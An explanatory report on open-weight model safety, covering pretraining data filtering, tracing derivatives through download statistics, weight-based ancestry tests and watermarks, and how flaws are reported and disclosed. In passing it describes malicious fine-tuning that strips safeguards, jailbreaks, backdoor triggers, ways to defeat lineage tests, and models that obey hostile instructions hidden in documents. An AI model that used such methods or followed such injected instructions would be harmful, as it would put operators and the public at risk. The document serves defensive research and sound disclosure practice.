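The strongest result in favour of filtering comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, who found that it could be over ten times more effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. The UK AI Security Institute says that people can undo current fine-tuned defences in minutes, using a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than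 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also threw out many harmless documents.

But Wallace and colleagues (2025) tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. The results may differ because the teams filtered differently, but it is hard to be sure because model cards often don't report how much data developers removed or how hard they looked for it. In studies so far, filtering seems to work better for removing whole areas of science than for removing narrow topics or preventing tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering therefore looks promising for biology, but a developer has to test whether it worked on the model it plans to release.

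Even successful filtering doesn't remove all the risk. A model trained without information on biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers put a textbook or scientific paper in the prompt, and anyone running an open-weight model can connect it to a search tool. Filtering is also poorly suited to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. And even if a model withstands thousands of steps of malicious fine-tuning, an attacker who already has the right data may need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to overcome that resistance.

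A developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from the beginning. Few companies will do that after announcing a release date, so developers need to test the filter on smaller models first.

### What ten developers' documents mention

Casper and colleagues studied which precautions developers report. They chose the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released language models that year. They then read the technical documents for each organisation's most popular model, looking for five kinds of safety measure.

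| Measure | Models whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Safety-related curation of training data | 6 of 10 |
| Training to make safeguards harder to remove | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of altered versions | 1 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Provenance methods, which help trace a model and its derivatives | 0 of 10 |

The six accounts of data curation ranged in length from a few sentences for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 to a full section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Some described later safety training rather than the removal of hazardous material from the start. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing altered versions of a model, and it devoted a separate paper to those tests.

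Developers may have used measures that these documents don't mention. Companies leave things out to protect commercial secrets, to avoid helping attackers, or because nobody requires them to publish the details. Casper and colleagues give three possible explanations for the gaps, which the survey can't distinguish: developers don't use the measures, they use them without saying so, or the methods aren't yet good enough to use.

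A mention also doesn't show that a measure worked, since the survey didn't judge quality. The survey counts gpt-oss among the six models with data curation, even though Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective on it. In the model card for Inkling, which came too late for the survey, Thinking Machines writes that data processing "may include" filtering for "safety or other objectives", so readers can't tell whether it removed any hazardous material at all. The UK AI Security Institute has written a checklist of questions that developers could answer when they release a model, and specific answers would be far more useful than Inkling's statement.

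Z.AI mentioned none of the five measures in its documents for GLM-4.5, one of the ten models. A year later, it described the staged release of GLM-5.3 in detail. The company may have changed how it releases models, or only how much it writes down. Someone choosing between models in 2025 could not know which precautions it had taken.

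## Tracing copies and modified versions

When someone finds a flaw in an open-weight model, the developer needs to know who is running the model and which derivatives share the flaw. Fine-tuning often leaves a parent model's weaknesses in place. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites research in which hostile prompts worked better on a fine-tuned model when they were written for its parent than when they were written for an unrelated model. Knowing a derivative's ancestry also helps in testing it for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger, because one detection method works less well without the original model's weights.

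Nobody keeps a register of copies or modified versions, so developers and researchers have to trace them through download records, labels on hosting platforms, public code and internet scans. They can also compare the models themselves, which helps where labels are missing or wrong.

### Download counts

A model's download count measures requests for a file, so it can overstate how many times the model was downloaded. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform usually counts each request for a small settings file in the model's folder, including requests that only ask about the file without fetching it. If someone copies a whole folder of files in GGUF, a format popular on personal computers, each file can add to the count. The count can also be too low. According to a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing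 zero?*, software that fetches only the weights may never request the settings file, so a model in regular use can appear to have no downloads.

Much of the download traffic comes from automatic processes. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, and found that outdated software kept loading old models that hardly anyone was using. For example, the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, had set up automated tests that download a small model called OPT-125M. To get closer to real use, the team counted one download per user per day. For many of its results, it also ignored downloads of models more than a year old. The age limit removes many automatic downloads, but it also excludes people who still use old models and may be running versions with known flaws.

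Many people also get a model from someone other than its developer. Lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. DeepSeek came next with 9.6%. A developer that looks only at its own page will miss everyone who used a repackaged copy.

Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says that paying organisations can see daily download totals for each model, including repeat downloads by the same user. Those on the most expensive plan can pay extra for a log of individual requests, which gives the time, the country and a scrambled code in place of the user's account or internet address. A developer can count the codes to estimate how many different people downloaded a model, but can't use them to identify anyone. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents the developer from using the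 log to warn them.

### Declared parents

People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can name its parent in a field called "base model". *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used this field to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contained 146 derivatives. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had derivatives. The other 128 descended from those two, so if their uploaders had left the field blank, most of the tree would have been cut off from Granite.

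*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face neither requires nor checks the field that names a model's parent, and that over 60% of its models leave it blank. Some of these models have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, but others are derivatives whose makers didn't say so. A blank field therefore doesn't show whether a model is a derivative.

Even when a model's full ancestry is recorded, information can get lost from one version to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models had a model card, and that cards tended to become shorter and more standardised from parent to derivative. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes in ways that departed from the original terms. So someone who downloads a derivative several generations later may never see a warning or condition that the first developer wrote.

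### Flagged models in code and public applications

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) examined where models go after people download them. The researchers started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe. They searched for the models' exact names in public code repositories on GitHub, and looked for software packages that came from those repositories. They also followed "base model" labels to find derivatives, and searched Hugging Face Spaces, where people publish demonstration applications.

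| Where they looked | Flagged models in use there | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Applications on Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

One of the flagged models is a small sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text such as a customer review is positive or negative. It had over 655,000 downloads. Nguyen and colleagues found its name in 594 places across 449 repositories, and in 82 public applications. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, an open-source tool for automating work. Its developers use the classifier in a plug-in and package the code for others to install. A business that installs such a package could come to depend on the classifier without having chosen it.

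Other people had fine-tuned the classifier into 24 derivatives, which had 11,925 downloads in total, about half the downloads for all 419 derivatives in the study. The scanner had flagged the classifier because of a file in the "pickle" format, which can contain code that runs when the file is opened. Only four of the derivatives had moved to a safer format. The scanner hadn't checked most of the 24 derivatives, though several set off a milder warning.

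The flags in this study mostly concern unsafe files like this one. They don't show whether a language model flatters its users or will explain how to make a weapon. Of the 289 models that Nguyen and colleagues examined more closely, 237 had flags for code that could run when someone loaded the file, 59 had flags for unsafe operations while the model was running, and none had a flag for a backdoor. The same searches would work for a list of models that give dangerous answers, but someone would first have to test models to compile it.

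Finding a model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. The most common name, with 976 appearances in 350 repositories, was that of a tiny model Hugging Face made for software tests. But the search missed private code, renamed copies and names that a program assembles only while running. It also found derivatives only if their makers had declared the parent model. Nguyen and colleagues think their counts probably understate the true exposure. That seems right for the number of projects involved, but the study didn't measure how many were attacked.

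The paper did examine how some of the programs load the models. In the most common software frameworks, it found 553 places where the code left the model's particular weakness open, either because the loading command had no protection or because the programmer hadn't used it. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check on where the file came from. A programmer who doesn't check a file's origin when loading it is also unlikely to notice a later warning about it.

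Public applications are easier to follow up than code, because each has a page and an owner. But companies usually run their products elsewhere and don't publish the code, so Spaces contains many demonstrations but few of the services that many customers use.

### Scanning for exposed servers

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. It normally accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting lets it accept them from anywhere on the internet. SentinelLABS is the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Its *Silent Brothers* reports that, over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 computers exposed this way in 130 countries.

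That total is much larger than the number of machines available at any one time. Scans found 36% of the machines only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. A scan also gives an internet address, which may not lead to a person. The researchers couldn't classify the network for 16% or 19% of the machines, depending on the method. More than half were on the kind of telecom networks that serve homes, where a developer has little chance of finding out whom to contact.

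The results are more useful for learning which models people run. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common families by every measure the researchers used. Nearly half of the machines had models in the same compressed format. If that format caused a fault in how a model handles text, a large share of these machines could be affected at once, so the developer would know to fix that version first.

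The scan provides less evidence about misuse, partly because a system prompt shows how someone set up a model but not what anyone then asked it to do. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters, 29 January 2026) reports that the researchers could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity, which is about 2% of all the models they saw. They had no such evidence either way for the other three-quarters. SentinelLABS counted at least 201 machines with standard "uncensored" prompts that remove safety limits.

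The scan couldn't find copies of Ollama left on the default setting, and it didn't look for other programs that run models. A hospital that keeps its model inside its own network, as it should to protect its patients, won't appear in such a scan.

### Inferring ancestry from the weights

If a derivative's maker hasn't named its parent, researchers can look for evidence in the weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with quite different weights, even if they learn from the same data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative's weights still resemble its parent's.

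Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this resemblance into a statistical test. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, and their order makes no difference. If someone swaps two units along with all their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. A derivative normally keeps its parent's order, but a separately trained model has no reason to share it. To test whether models A and B are related, the researchers:

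1. measure how closely A's weights match B's, position by position;
2. make T copies of A and shuffle the units in each copy at random;
3. count the shuffled copies that match B at least as well as the original A does, and call this number k (they settle exact ties at random);
4. calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

If the models are unrelated, A's original order is equally likely to have any rank among the T + 1 versions, so it comes first with probability 1/(T + 1). A very small p-value is therefore strong evidence that the models share an ancestor.

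Suppose A has three units with one weight each, 2, 5 and 9, and the matching weights in B are 2.1, 4.8 and 9.3. Three units can be arranged in six orders, and here the five shuffled copies happen to cover the other five orders.

| Order of A's weights | Total difference from B |
|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 (original) | 0.6 |
| 5, 2, 9 | 6.0 |
| 2, 9, 5 | 8.6 |
| 9, 2, 5 | 14.0 |
| 5, 9, 2 | 14.4 |
| 9, 5, 2 | 14.4 |

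The original order matches best by far, so k is 0 and p is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is weak evidence, because an unrelated model would do as well one time in six. With thousands of units, there are far more possible orders, so researchers can make as many shuffled copies as they have time for. Zhu and colleagues used 99, so the smallest p-value they could get was 1/100, or 0.01. If 59 of the 99 copies had matched at least as well as the original, p would have been 0.60.

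They tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. All 69 related pairs got the minimum p-value of 0.01. The four examples they give of Llama 2 paired with an unrelated model had p-values from 0.26 to 0.98. The test still recognised Llemma, a mathematics model made by further training a Llama 2 derivative, as related to Llama 2, even though the additional training came to more than a third of Llama 2's own. A faster version, which calculates the p-value without making shuffled copies, confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Llama 2.

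Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which is easy and doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that first matches the corresponding units in the two models. It can compare models of different designs, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It also worked after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. Its results behaved like p-values in experiments, but this isn't mathematically guaranteed.

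Neither test shows whether one of two related models descends from the other or both descend from a third. A developer tracing a flaw needs to know which, and release dates can help. Further training may also have removed the parent's flaw from a derivative, so someone still has to test the derivative even when there is a match.

### Searching two million models

Comparing two models is cheap, but Hugging Face has more than two million. If n is the number of models, the number of different pairs is n(n − 1)/2. For two million models, that gives:

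2,000,000 × 1,999,999 / 2 = 1,999,999,000,000

That is almost two trillion comparisons, which would take one computer about 63 years at a thousandth of a second each. The search would also produce about 20 billion false matches, because nearly all of these pairs are unrelated and a p-value threshold of 0.01 wrongly flags one unrelated pair in a hundred. The faster version of the test avoids this problem because it can produce far smaller p-values for related models, which allows a much stricter threshold.

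Comparing each model only with well-known base models reduces the work. With a list of 100, two million models need 200 million comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that takes this approach. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model, instead of the full 15 gigabytes or so for one with seven billion weights, and compares that sample with a database of possible parents. In a trial on 15 models with eight possible parents, it correctly identified all 13 parents that were there to find and raised no false alarms. The trial was small, though, and because the organisations behind those models had openly documented their origins, it doesn't show how well the tool would work if someone tried to hide a model's parent.

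This search also can't find a parent model that isn't on the list, such as an obscure derivative that introduced its own flaw. It has to continue indefinitely because new models keep arriving, possibly thousands a day according to Casper and colleagues. Hugging Face is in the best position to do this, since it already stores the files and could check each model when it is uploaded.

Sometimes an investigator can't get a model's weights, for example when a company runs a derivative behind its own website. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, look for statistical similarities in the models' answers instead. Simple comparisons like this can mislead, because Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of Llama 2, the model it is derived from, than some unrelated models' predictions did. *Reconstructing LLM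 Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* proposes a method that uses the probability each model assigns to a given answer to try to work out which model came first. That would help to separate parent models from sibling models, but only where the company running the model reveals these probabilities.

### Watermarks in the weights

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by adding a watermark before release. Anyone running an open-weight model can turn off software that marks its answers, so a more durable watermark has to be part of the weights.

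One way to trace copies of a model is to give it a secret behaviour. The developer fine-tunes the model to give a particular reply to a meaningless string of text. Later, the developer can send that string to a suspect application and look for the reply, without access to the weights. But if the string becomes public, someone can train the model not to respond to it.

Another type of mark is a faint pattern in the model's weights. In a simple version, the developer draws up a secret list of plus and minus signs, one for each weight, and nudges each weight slightly up or down to match. To check a suspect copy, the developer subtracts the original, unmarked weights from the copy's weights, multiplies each difference by its secret sign and adds up the results. The total is large for a marked copy because every nudge adds to it, whereas in an unmarked copy the positive and negative results roughly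 cancel out. Changes from ordinary fine-tuning don't follow the secret signs, so they mostly cancel out too, and the pattern can survive.

However, Casper and colleagues report that watermarks intended to show up in a model's output can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging, compression or pruning (removing parts of the model). Some watermarks embedded as patterns in the weights are considerably harder to remove, but people can still do it by combining several kinds of modification. There is also no standard test of how well a watermark survives a realistic series of changes, such as compression followed by fine-tuning. Before accusing anyone of breaking a licence, a developer needs to know how well its watermark survives such changes and how often its detector gives false alarms.

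Even a perfect watermark in a publicly released model would identify the model but not the person who copied it, because everyone downloads the same file. During a staged release, a developer could give each vetted researcher a copy with a slightly different watermark and use it to trace a leak. Developers can't add a watermark to copies that people have already downloaded, so comparing weights is usually the only way to trace models released without one.

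Downstream developers who are willing to cooperate could in principle use "proof of training", a cryptographic method, to show how they trained a model, for example that they left out a certain kind of data or applied a particular safety method. Casper and colleagues think this requires too much computation to be practical for models with billions of weights. Until that changes, filling in the "base model" field honestly is much easier and would already close many of the gaps in the family trees.

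### Merging, distillation and private use

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. The merged model has several parents, but most methods for inferring ancestry assume only one. If someone merges two derivatives of Llama, a test may correctly link the result to Llama. But if only one of those derivatives had a dangerous flaw, the developer also needs to know how much that derivative contributed. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool meant to break a merged model down into its parents, but Casper and colleagues list measuring each parent's contribution as an unsolved problem.

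Distillation leaves even less evidence, because a model trained to imitate another's answers can acquire its flaws without sharing any weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights. The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 started from existing Qwen and Llama models, so comparing weights would link them to Alibaba's or Meta's models but not to R1. DeepSeek disclosed where these models came from, but someone who distils a model without permission has good reason not to, and a watermark in the teacher's weights may not carry over to the distilled model.

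Developers can't trace private use of a model, even when nobody has changed or disguised it. Suppose a hospital downloads a model once, copies it to ten servers on its own network and uses it to summarise patients' notes. Hugging Face's log will show a scrambled code. The hospital's code isn't on GitHub, its servers don't answer scans from outside, and no researcher can examine its weights. A criminal running a model at home is equally hard to find, but the hospital would want to hear about a flaw and would probably act on a warning. Its staff may also be the first to notice a flaw, and the developer will learn of it only if they report it.

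## Public repositories and other places to send a report

Suppose a hospital runs its own copy of Llama, and staff notice that the model's summaries of patients' notes sometimes leave out drug allergies. They can report this publicly, on a web page anyone can read, or privately, through a form, an email address or a programme that pays for reports. Meta has no list of the other hospitals running Llama, so a private report helps those hospitals only if Meta later publishes a warning. They could find a public report the same day, but so could anyone who wanted to exploit the fault.

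### How an issue tracker works

An issue tracker is a list of problems attached to a project on a site such as GitHub. A report usually goes through four steps.

1. **Someone opens an issue.** They need a free account, and they write a title and a description. The hospital's staff would name the version of the model and include an invented patient's notes that produce the fault.
2. **Other users try to reproduce it.** They may confirm the fault, fail to find it, or argue that the model is working as intended.
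3. **The maintainers label and answer it.** Maintainers are the people who run the project, and they use labels to sort issues by topic. Meta's *Issues*, a page from an older Llama tracker, has a "model-access" label for questions about getting permission to download.
4. **The maintainers close it.** They may have fixed the fault, explained it or decided to do nothing. A closed issue normally stays readable, so a company choosing a model a year later can still find it.

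Reproducing the fault is especially important for language models, because strange output often comes from the reporter's own software. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 705 confirmed failures from the official GitHub trackers for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. In 239 of them the model ran but gave faulty output, and in 139 of those (58%) the cause was the user's settings or a problem with the surrounding software or hardware. If a second hospital with a different setup also sees allergies disappear, the model itself becomes the more likely cause.

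### Private channels and discussion pages

| Channel | Who can read the report | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public issue tracker | Anyone | Other users can confirm the fault and find the record later | Attackers can read it too |
| Private form | The developer | Easy for people who aren't programmers | Other users get no warning |
| Security email | The developer's security staff | Both sides can discuss a dangerous detail | The staff may only deal with conventional security bugs |
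| Paid bounty programme | The developer, and sometimes a company that runs the programme | Money attracts skilled testers | Narrow rules on what counts |
| Discussion page on a hosting platform | Anyone | People can see it where they download the model | Each derivative has its own page |

Many people download repackaged copies of a model, which have their own pages on hosting platforms. Someone who finds a fault may report it to the person who repackaged the model, and the original developer may never see the report.

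A GitHub project can combine a public tracker with a private channel by adding a file called SECURITY.md, which tells people how to report a vulnerability. *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain* (2025) notes that these files typically cover where to report, how soon to expect a reply, when the reporter may publish, and what is in scope. Maintainers most often ask for reports by email.

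*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied how 264 companies that build AI products accept reports of vulnerabilities. It found that 40% pay bounties, 16% accept reports under a published policy without paying, 8% give only a contact address, and 36% have no public channel. Among companies that make the models themselves, only 8% lack a channel.

Even where a channel exists, its rules may exclude the most relevant problems. Only 48 of the companies mention AI flaws in their policies. Of the policies that list jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, three accept them and eight exclude them. Ten policies accept harmful or insecure output and twelve exclude it, while one accepts invented facts and six exclude them. All nine policies that list unauthorised access to data accept it. Yet most of the 320 real incidents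 Piao and colleagues examined at these companies concerned harmful content.

Companies give practical reasons for these exclusions. Google's policy says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. OpenAI's policy says that some model problems "cannot be fixed directly". These are fair reasons not to pay for a report, but the developer still needs to know about the problem. Some companies accept such reports through a separate, unpaid channel.

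Third parties can also offer rewards for reports. 0din runs a bounty programme that covers models from Meta, IBM, Cohere and BigScience, though its rules differ between models. For example, it won't pay for reports that IBM's Granite can be made to discuss illegal drugs.

### Meta's four routes for Llama

In its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, Meta asks people to report violations of the policy and problems that could lead to them, and lists four places to send reports. The Llama 4 policy, which AboutCode's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025* reproduces, lists the same four.

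| What the person wants to report | Where Meta asks them to send it |
|---|---|
| Issues with the model | A public tracker on GitHub |
| Risky content the model generated | An online feedback form |
| Bugs and security concerns | Meta's bounty programme |
| Breaches of the policy, or unlicensed use | An email address |

This is more than many developers provide, but the categories overlap. A missing allergy is an issue with the model and could also count as risky content. A jailbreak could fit three of the four categories. Neither policy includes guidance on which route to choose in such cases, or a warning against posting a dangerous method on the public tracker.

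Meta's bounty programme is the strictest of the four. For language models, Meta asks for reports of serious privacy or security problems, such as a way to extract training data, and directs other feedback elsewhere. The hospital's report would therefore not qualify. The minimum reward is $500, and if several people report the same problem, Meta normally pays only the first.

Meta's bug bounty programme received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 across all the company's products and paid for nearly 600, or about 6%, according to *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). The unpaid reports would include duplicates and minor faults, so not all of them were worthless. Meta mentions "several impactful reports" about its generative AI tools but doesn't say how many concerned Llama.

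The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores what AI developers disclose, gives Meta credit for having a bounty programme that covers its model. This is generous, because the reason given is that the programme includes Meta AI, which is a hosted assistant rather than the model itself. Meta gets no credit on whether it explains how it handles reports of security incidents or misuse, or on whether it summarises the feedback it receives. Someone who emails Meta about misuse can't tell how soon to expect an answer or whether the company will publish what it finds.

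The lack of published findings also makes it harder to follow Meta's rule that anyone who builds on Llama must tell end users about known dangers. A company can test for dangers itself, but the tracker is the only one of the four routes where it can regularly see what others have found.

Llama 4's policy may also discourage reports. It forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safety measures, and that rule has no exception for testing, so someone who reports a jailbreak may have to admit to breaking it.

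### What people report in public

Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / meta-llama/llama-models issues and pull requests* is an index, from about January 2025, of Meta's current Llama issue tracker. It lists 72 issues from the preceding four months. About a third are about downloading or installing models, and the issue with the most comments (24) was about a refused download. Many of the others are about error messages, prompt formats or how a model is built. A few are spam, including an announcement in Arabic of a new motorcycle. One title contains what looks like a person's name and date of birth.

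None of the 72 issue titles mentions a safety problem. A safety report could be behind a vague title such as "Help", but we can't tell from this list how often Meta answers safety reports. The closest evidence is five issues whose titles complain about a model's behaviour, such as looping endlessly or giving different answers with the same settings. Four of those had no comments. Across the whole list, 25 issues had no comments, and the comments on the rest may have come from other users.

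Llama's older tracker had even less discussion. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / meta-llama / llama issue stats*, from February 2025, recorded an average of 4.88 comments per issue overall but only 0.77 for issues from the past year. This doesn't prove that Meta had become less responsive in general, because newer issues had had less time to attract comments and Meta had by then moved its main Llama repository to a new address. But people still opened 143 issues on the old tracker that year, so Meta needed to direct them to the new one.

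Broader studies also find mostly technical complaints. Yu and colleagues started with all 5,302 issues posted on the three model families' official trackers up to April 2025. Of the 705 failures they confirmed, 431 were crashes. Most complaints about output concerned garbled, repetitive or cut-off text, and none of the categories they describe covers dangerous advice. However, they selected issues by keywords such as "error", "crash" and "slow". A report that a model had encouraged self-harm could easily contain none of them.

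*When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by drawing a random sample. The team collected 4,250 discussion threads from the Hugging Face pages of 38 popular models, including image and video models, and read 662. Only four dealt with bias or content moderation, compared with 85 about permission to use a model. The complaints about moderation were mainly that it was too strict. The team left out very short posts and at least one model whose page consisted mainly of political arguments, so it may have missed some complaints about bias. Even so, complaints about bias or moderation are clearly rare on the pages of popular models.

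*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) looked for security problems in 205,667 discussions from Hugging Face and about two million from GitHub. Searching for words such as "vulnerability" found about 1% of the discussions, while a trained classifier picked out 14%, or 312,868. Only 320 of these linked to an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so someone who relied on the catalogue would miss nearly everything that users had discussed.

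The total is higher than the number of real threats. In a manual check, about 13% of the posts the classifier selected weren't about security, and the team also counted crashes caused by incompatible software. The team's detailed analysis of 753 posts is more useful.

| Where the problem lay | Times it came up | Times a solution came up |
|---|---|---|
| Software and computer systems | 945 | 369 |
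| Outside tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| The model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The last two columns don't match one to one, because a single solution can address several problems, but there is still a large shortage of solutions for models and data. For problems with a model, people mostly suggested rewording prompts or adding filters around it. A public report about a model's behaviour will therefore often warn readers of a problem without giving them a way to fix it.

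These studies don't show why safety reports are so rare. Users may not notice safety problems, may report them privately, or may think a page full of technical questions is the wrong place to raise them. A developer can at least address the last possibility by asking for safety reports and keeping them separate from requests for technical help.

### ROOST's repository and a smaller developer

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) runs the Model Community, a repository focused on feedback about models. It launched the repository in late 2025 alongside gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model from OpenAI that can apply any content policy its operator writes. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the model as a permanent resource that nobody can withdraw or roll back, but nobody can withdraw its faults either.

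ROOST asks people to post evaluations, findings and feedback about a model in the repository's discussions, and to use issues for suggestions about the community. It also holds regular office hours, where users can talk to the people who make the models. On its Hugging Face page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI commits to using this feedback in future releases.

ROOST's *Open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon* describes a group that tested whether the guard model would call controversial statements "good" when it had no policy to apply. A public report of this kind is especially useful because operators can write a more precise policy themselves without waiting for OpenAI. For faults that need a new version of the model, they depend on OpenAI's commitment, which has no timetable. The repository has a separate security policy, but ROOST's introduction to the community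 gives no time limit for replies.

Smaller developers may have nowhere to receive reports except the discussion page that Hugging Face provides. Nguyen and colleagues describe a report posted on the page for vicuna-13b-free, a fine-tuned language model uploaded under the name "reeducator". A user wrote that the model added unrequested web links, which could lead to phishing sites, and connected this to poorly processed training data. Anyone about to download the model there could see the warning, but someone who got a copy elsewhere probably wouldn't.

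Users also repeatedly warned Alpha-VLLM, the developer of an image generator, that it had published its model in the unsafe pickle format, and recommended a safer one. These warnings gave attackers little help, since pickle's weakness was already well known, and readers could protect themselves by not loading the file.

### Publishing a flaw that nobody can patch everywhere

People who find a vulnerability in ordinary software often use coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the developer first, wait for a fix, and publish once users can install it. This works less well for an open-weight model, because many copies will never get the fix. Waiting doesn't protect those copies, but publishing an attack method may expose them for as long as people use them.

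The best reason to publish is that users can often protect themselves without a new model. A hospital that knows about the missing allergies can check each summary against its pharmacy records. Publishing is also clearly right when an attack is already under way. Nguyen and colleagues describe how attackers tampered with Ultralytics, a widely used AI software package, to make it secretly mine cryptocurrency. Developers noticed a discrepancy in the package, and used a public thread with over 150 interactions to work out what had happened and share ways to limit the damage. Formal disclosure through a vulnerability database can take up to 392 days.

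The main argument against publishing is that it also informs attackers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) replies that malicious hackers will make time to rebuild an attack, while defenders have little time and need clear details. It therefore favours releasing working code where appropriate. This argument is convincing when the attackers are skilled, but many people who could copy a working jailbreak could not have invented it.

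To compare these effects using invented numbers, suppose 10,000 organisations run assistants built on a model that obeys hostile instructions hidden in documents, and attackers succeed against 1% of those organisations each year.

| What the reporter publishes | Organisations still exposed | Yearly attack rate | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| A warning with the full method | 7,000 | 3% | 210 |
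| A warning without the method | 7,000 | 1.2% | 84 |

In both cases where the reporter publishes something, 30% of the organisations protect themselves. If *a* is the share that does so, publishing reduces the number of victims only if the attack rate rises by less than a factor of:

1 / (1 − a)

For 30%, that factor is about 1.43, so the benefit disappears once attacks on the remaining organisations become 43% more common. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real flaw, but the example shows why how much detail a public report gives can matter more than whether it is published.

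The calculation also assumes that the people running the model are the ones at risk. If someone runs a model at home to get help with a weapon, a warning to operators won't stop them, and a published jailbreak makes their task easier.

A private period is most useful when the recipient of the report can act during it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) covers flaws in software that loads models. The researchers told the maintainers privately, helped them design fixes, and withheld exploitable details until both sides had agreed on a schedule. Hosting platforms can also act on private reports. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four malicious models that researchers reported to Hugging Face's security team and also warned about publicly.

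*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* advises researchers to contact affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. For open-weight models, it asks them to do their best to alert the developer or the hosting platform. If the flaw is in the weights, the developer can use that time to prepare a new version, update a guard model or alert services that run the model for customers. Meta's bounty rules, as quoted by Stanford CRFM, ask only for "reasonable time", which leaves a reporter unsure when they may warn anyone else.

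### Which reports belong in private

A practical rule is to report a problem privately first if publishing it would expose private information or give someone a working method of causing serious harm that they couldn't easily find elsewhere. All other reports can go on the public tracker.

Under this rule, people should privately report a jailbreak that produces usable instructions for a weapon, the secret trigger for a backdoor, a prompt that makes a model reveal personal data from its training, or evidence that names a crime victim or suspected offender. They should publicly report missing allergies, biased answers, flattery and refusals of harmless requests. They should also publicly report that ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, provided that the report doesn't include instructions for dangerous use.

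If attackers are already using a flaw, users need a public warning immediately, although the reporter can leave out details that would help other attackers. Otherwise, the reporter and the developer should agree on a date to publish a warning, and 90 days is a sensible limit. The date should apply even if the developer has no fix, because users may be able to switch models or stop using one for a risky task. The method for exploiting the flaw can stay private for longer, perhaps permanently, if it would still cause serious harm when used on old copies of the model.

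Some reporters won't know how dangerous their discovery is. They should report it privately first, because they can publish a private report later but can't take back a public one. This only works if someone reads the private reports, so a developer that never answers them will push people towards publishing everything.

### What a good reporting repository contains

The developer should list the models and versions a repository covers and state that harmful answers, bias and failed safeguards count as problems. Technical questions should have a separate page, or they will make the safety reports hard to find, as they would on Llama's tracker. The developer also needs to say whether it wants reports about derivatives. In Nguyen and colleagues' data from Hugging Face, derivatives averaged 1.69 security discussions each, compared with 2.55 for base models, and some of the derivatives' problems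 may have come from their parent models.

A template helps people include what others need to reproduce the fault. Yu and colleagues couldn't identify the cause of 20 failures, typically because the report and the discussion under it lacked information. The template should also tell people not to post patients' details, passwords or a working method for serious harm. This warning has to appear before the text box, since other users may read an issue within minutes.

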